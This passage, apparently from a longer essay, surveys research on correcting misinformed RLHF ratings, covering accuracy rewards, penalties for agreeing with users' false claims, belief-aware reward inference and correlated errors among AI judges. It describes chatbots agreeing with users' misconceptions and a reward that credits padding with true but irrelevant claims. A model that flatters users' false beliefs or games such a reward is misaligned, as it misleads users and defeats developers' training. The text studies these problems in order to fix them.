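A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines a rater's judgment of the facts with their reaction to everything else in the response. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing each one for the role raters play in it. Raters may be applying the designers' standards for them, supplying evidence, or exercising some authority of their own over how the chatbot behaves. On this view, a rater's opinion about antibiotics is evidence that better evidence can overrule, while the same rater's dislike of a curt tone may deserve weight simply because the chatbot is meant to serve people like them.

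Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, collected factual judgments in two stages, using questions that people had typed into a Chinese search engine. The first annotator marked whether each sentence of an answer matched supporting documents. A second annotator saw that mark, judged whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason for the verdict. This annotator was encouraged to consult web searches, reference works and specialist databases.

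Whether an answer matches its supporting document and whether it is true are separate judgments. For example, George Orwell wrote the novel *1984* in 1948 and published it in 1949. If the document gives only the publication date, an answer that he wrote the book in 1949 seems to match it but is wrong. An answer about antibiotics could likewise match an outdated web page and be false, or contradict the page and be true.

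A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds would have to find a source for that claim, and would probably find several against it. The written reason also gives a supervisor something to check, unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone. One weakness is that the second annotator sees the first one's verdict and may lean towards it. The procedure is also slow, so a developer could use it for only a small share of answers.

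Reward models trained on these labels were still poor at detecting errors. Ma and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that are flagged. Their best model scored 0.34 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.32 for a model trained on the correctness labels alone. Annotators had marked about 87% of answers as correct, so a model that never flagged an error could be right most of the time. Detection got worse with further training that rewarded only correct verdicts, and improved only when the researchers added an extra reward for catching errors.

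An easier change is to let raters say that they don't know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends adding "unsure" or "cannot judge" options, tracking how often raters choose them, and never penalising them for it. In the American poll, 27% believed that antibiotics cure viral infections, 28% were unsure and 45% knew that they don't. If every rater had to choose, and four in five of the unsure raters chose a confidently worded false answer, that answer would get 49% of the votes. If all the unsure raters abstained, it would get 37.5%. The option wouldn't correct the votes of raters who are sure of a false belief.

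The developer could give those raters the relevant facts before asking for a rating, although some would still keep their belief. Experiments on people's beliefs about an AI system and its surroundings suggest that a short text can change both those beliefs and the ratings people give.

### A separate reward for accuracy

A developer with a source of factual verdicts can use them in training as a second reward, alongside the reward from thumbs ratings. The simplest method is to add the two. In the running example, the thumbs reward for F, the claim that antibiotics cure colds, is 0.50 higher than the reward for T, the correct answer. A bonus of 1 for accurate answers puts T ahead by 0.50.

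The same bonus fails when raters favor a false answer more strongly. Suppose that on another question the false answer has an approval rate of 88% and the true one 50%. The false answer's reward is then about 2 higher, and it is still about 1 higher after the true answer receives the bonus. This can happen whenever the reward is a weighted sum of approval and a bonus for truth, because a large enough gap in approval outweighs the bonus.

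A minimum standard removes that option. One way to impose it is to multiply the predicted approval rate by 1 if the answer is accurate and by 0 if it is not, so that no amount of approval can rescue a false answer. The table compares the methods at an optimisation pressure of 5, for a chatbot that gives each false answer 10% of the time before training:

| Reward | False answer about colds | False answer with 88% approval |
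|---|---|---|
| Thumbs only | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Thumbs plus a bonus of 1 for accuracy | 0.9% | 94% |
| Approval rate multiplied by accuracy | 0.7% | 0.9% |

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested an all-or-nothing standard of this kind, without using thumbs ratings. Their system retrieved web pages relevant to each answer, and a language model checked the whole answer against them. The answer received a reward of 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

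In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, an all-or-nothing reward worked better than a graded reward based on the share of claims that the evidence supported. The all-or-nothing reward reduced the larger model's rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, and the model still made nearly as many correct claims as before. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under the graded reward. Chen and colleagues explain that a graded reward can give partial credit for changes in style that merely look more factual.

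"I don't know" always passes a minimum standard because it contains no errors. That answer is desirable when the chatbot can't answer correctly, and Chen and colleagues' model learned to decline more short questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. But a chatbot that can answer the question about colds correctly should do so. Multiplying accuracy by approval, as in the table, would discourage empty answers, because users seldom like them.

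The checker's mistakes also do more harm when a single rejected claim is enough to fail an answer. If the checker examines claims one at a time and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones, an entirely accurate answer with 20 claims has only about a 54% chance of passing, so short answers would have an unfair advantage.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduced the cost of checking claims by training probes to detect invented ones from the chatbot's internal activity. They trained the probes on labels from a larger language model, which had used web search to classify claims as supported or invented. When a probe flagged a claim, the chatbot could keep, withdraw or correct it. Its reward was the product of three scores, which measured how well it had fixed the error, whether the text was readable and whether it stayed on topic.

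The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and grading each attempted fix cost about a ninetieth as much as using the larger model. Most of the reduction came from flagging and correcting claims while the chatbot was writing. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own, so a developer who removed the probes after training would lose most of the benefit. The probes were trained on the larger model's verdicts, so they would tend to pass any misconception that it had marked as true.

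### When true but irrelevant claims raise the reward

Factual rewards can go wrong even when the checker is right about every claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues independently tested five training methods that use such rewards. They tried to reproduce each method's published results, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. With very few exceptions, no method made the shared model significantly more factual than it was without the training.

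One of the five, FactGRPO, has a reward whose main part is

*S* / (1 + *T*),

where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* is the number that the evidence supports. A claim counts whether or not it has anything to do with the question. A short answer that says only that antibiotics do not cure colds makes one claim, which is true, and scores 1/2. An answer that says they do cure colds and then adds nine true facts about the history of penicillin scores 9/11, or about 0.82. FactGRPO's full reward includes a score for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed too little to prevent this. In the biographies that the trained model wrote, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

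Such claims appeared in 36% of its biographies. Other models that wrote at length produced them at least as often, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the reward was flawed than that the chatbot learned to exploit it. By contrast, another method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but mainly because its biographies were roughly one sentence long and contained, on average, less than half a supported claim.

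The most relevant results on popular misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly. The model answered 41.6% correctly before training, 23.1% after FactGRPO and 17.0% after FAITH. FactAlign, which uses KTO but takes its labels from a factual check instead of users' ratings, reached 43.5%, an increase that could easily be chance. So replacing mistaken ratings with factual labels does not guarantee a chatbot that resists misconceptions.

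The comparison may underestimate the methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, with less computing power than the original teams used. When they tried to reproduce FactGRPO's results, they used about a tenth of the published amount of training. Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward was not among the five methods compared.

Measuring success was also difficult. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, a larger change than any training method had produced. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, the automatic checker was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a developer who used it to enforce a minimum standard would throw out many true answers.

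### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that keeps the thumbs reward but stops training from increasing agreement with a user's false claim. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the normally trained one, among those that agree with the false claim no more often than the base policy did.

The KL divergence between two policies has one component for the change in the overall share of agreeing answers and another for changes in the proportions among the agreeing answers and among the corrections. The adjustment with the smallest KL divergence therefore lowers the share of agreeing answers only to the base level and leaves those proportions unchanged. The chatbot keeps what it learned about which agreeing answers and which corrections people like best.

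Reducing the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor is equivalent to subtracting a constant, *λ*, from its reward. This multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−*kλ*). Ordinary training multiplies them by *M*_F/*M*_T, the ratio of the average e^(*k* × reward) among agreeing answers to that among correcting ones. The two effects cancel when

*λ* = (1/*k*) × ln(*M*_F/*M*_T).

If *M*_F is smaller than *M*_T, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the example with *k* = 5, *M*_F was 27.6 and *M*_T was 2.2, so *λ* is 0.50, which equals the advantage raters gave to F. Subtracting it brings F back from 58% to its original 10%.

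Subtracting a penalty of 0.50 does not bring F below 10%. The penalty stops training from making an error more common, but it does not remove what the chatbot learned in pre-training. Subtracting 1 instead would reduce F to 0.9%, as a bonus of 1 for accuracy did. But a larger penalty moves the chatbot further from the policy that raters preferred than the theorem requires.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the result might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at the base level, though agreement on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose that agreement with each of two false claims starts at 10%, and that the reward gaps are 0.50 and 1.00. A shared penalty of about 0.86 keeps the average at 10%, but agreement with the first claim falls to about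 2% and agreement with the second rises to 18%.

Either version needs a list of prompts in which the user's claim is false and a detector that can recognise agreement, such as a language model, a small trained classifier or a probe. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often only hint at their opinions, and a chatbot can endorse a claim by choosing which facts to mention. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses.

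The list matters because agreeing with the user is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement was often strongest in those cases, so penalising agreement on every prompt would also teach the chatbot to contradict users who were right. The penalty applies only when the user has revealed a false belief, so it would not apply to a neutral question about antibiotics. To cover neutral questions, the developer would have to penalise every answer that asserts F, which again requires knowing that F is false.

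Papadatos and Freedman showed earlier that subtracting a measure of agreement can reduce sycophancy when a system picks the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version in training, so it is unknown how much of a chatbot's usefulness that version would preserve.

### Allowing for what the rater believed

A misinformed rater may still want the right things. Someone who approves an inaccurate answer because they think it is accurate has shown that they value accuracy. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose inferring such values by treating the rating as a judgment of what the rater thought they saw.

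The main illustration is an earlier experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and a ball, and raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about the illusion could reward grasping instead of hovering.

In the mathematical version, each behaviour has a list of features, and the rater places a value on each feature. The rating is the sum of

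value of each feature × amount the rater believes is present,

while the true worth of the behaviour is the sum of

value of each feature × amount actually present.

If the developer knows what the rater believed, they can infer the rater's values from the ratings and then apply those values to the facts.

A rater who believes a false claim might give 5 points to a curt answer that asserts it and 1 point to a courteous answer that asserts the truth. Taken at face value, the ratings favour the false answer. But if the rater thought only the curt answer was accurate, its 5 points were for accuracy and the other answer's 1 point was for courtesy. A rater with the same values who knew the facts would give the false answer 0 points and the true one 6.

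#### When belief and preference look the same

Even a developer who knows exactly what raters believed can't always infer their values from their ratings. Suppose every answer the raters thought accurate also sounded confident, and every answer they thought inaccurate sounded hesitant. If they rated the confident answers 5 and the hesitant ones 0, they could care only about accuracy, only about confidence, or about both. The difference matters because real answers can be confident and wrong.

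Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty "ambiguity", meaning all the changes to the rater's values that would leave every rating the same but alter the true worth of some behaviour. It disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour can be reproduced by weighted combinations of the features that raters believed they saw. To remove it in the example, the developer would need ratings of an answer that seemed accurate but hesitant.

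Ratings alone are even less informative when the developer doesn't know what raters believe. A thumbs-down on T could come from someone who wants accurate advice and believes F, or from someone who knows the facts but wanted reassurance. The first rater would probably approve of T after learning the truth, while the second would still dislike it. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask raters what they believe or see how their ratings change when their beliefs do.

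Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, changed people's beliefs in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them university students. The participants helped plan a route for a cartoon elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, but everyone had the same goal. Those who thought the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the edge. The change in beliefs accounted for a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations in their feedback (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65).

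The shift appeared whether people compared two routes, corrected one or blocked the elf's path. A developer who ignored people's beliefs might conclude that they like long routes, when they only wanted to avoid a fall. Switching to another kind of feedback would not prevent this mistake. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs did not explain, so some participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

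*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports that people's preferences also depend partly on what they think the AI system can do, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs.

None of these studies corrected thumbs ratings of factual answers. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They first assume that the developer knows the rater's beliefs completely, then require only a model flexible enough to represent every possibility that fits the true beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal concepts of a large language model but have not tried it.

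For the question about colds, the method would also require the developer to know that F is false, and a developer who knows that could correct the answer directly. The method's main advantage would be to keep a misinformed rater's opinions about tone, length and clarity, which are still useful and would be lost if the developer discarded the ratings.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

If people's false beliefs cause the problem, a developer might prefer an AI judge that follows written principles. Shapira and colleagues interpret their results as support for such feedback. A principle can require the judge to rate a true correction above a pleasant falsehood, which addresses deference to the user. But a principle that requires only accuracy does not contain the fact about antibiotics, so the judge must either have learned it in training or look it up.

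Leading models probably know the outside evidence better than the public does, and they are accurate judges on many tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on 400 pairs of answers with an established winner. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same mistakes at 7.7 times the rate expected by chance, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. A majority vote of three independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

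Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more varied and its verdicts slightly more accurate. A panel of the same three models and three of Google's Gemini models was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and its majority was right 90% of the time. Adding five weaker models raised those figures to 3.8 votes and 91.5%, though the first three models alone were still more accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

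Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper judge's confident errors, even when given more opportunity to reason. The paper does not establish why. Some of the apparent errors may have been cases where the human raters who supplied the answer key disagreed.

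A judge's errors are especially harmful when the chatbot it evaluates makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own. They also underestimated models more accurate than themselves. An AI judge that treated F as true would therefore approve F in the chatbot's answers and mark down T in a better chatbot's answers.

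A judge model can pick up a false belief from pre-training text or from human ratings. If a developer then validates the judge by its agreement with crowdworkers, any false belief they share with the judge will make it look more accurate.

Some methods use no separate judge and reward a chatbot for answers that are consistent with its other answers to the same question. If the chatbot gives the correct answer, T, 90% of the time, this would strengthen T. But if earlier training on mistaken ratings had raised the false answer, F, to 58%, it would strengthen F. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

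*JABER* (2026) describes a method to avoid giving too much weight to agreement among judges. For each label, the method estimates both whether the label is correct and whether the people and AI judges who support it share a persistent bias. Either could explain their agreement, so the method updates the probabilities of both as new judgments arrive. However, if every new judge had learned the same misconception, their judgments would do little to show which explanation is right.

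A small set of answers that people have checked against reliable sources gives a developer better evidence than ratings alone. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using such a set to measure each judge's accuracy, find the errors that judges share and choose a voting method. The paper tested this approach on eight collections of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, and the approach selected an ordinary majority vote every time. The checked examples may therefore be more useful for finding the judges' errors than for finding a better way to combine their votes. They can reveal a popular misconception only if they include a question about it, and a random sample of 100 ordinary questions might easily contain none about antibiotics, for example.
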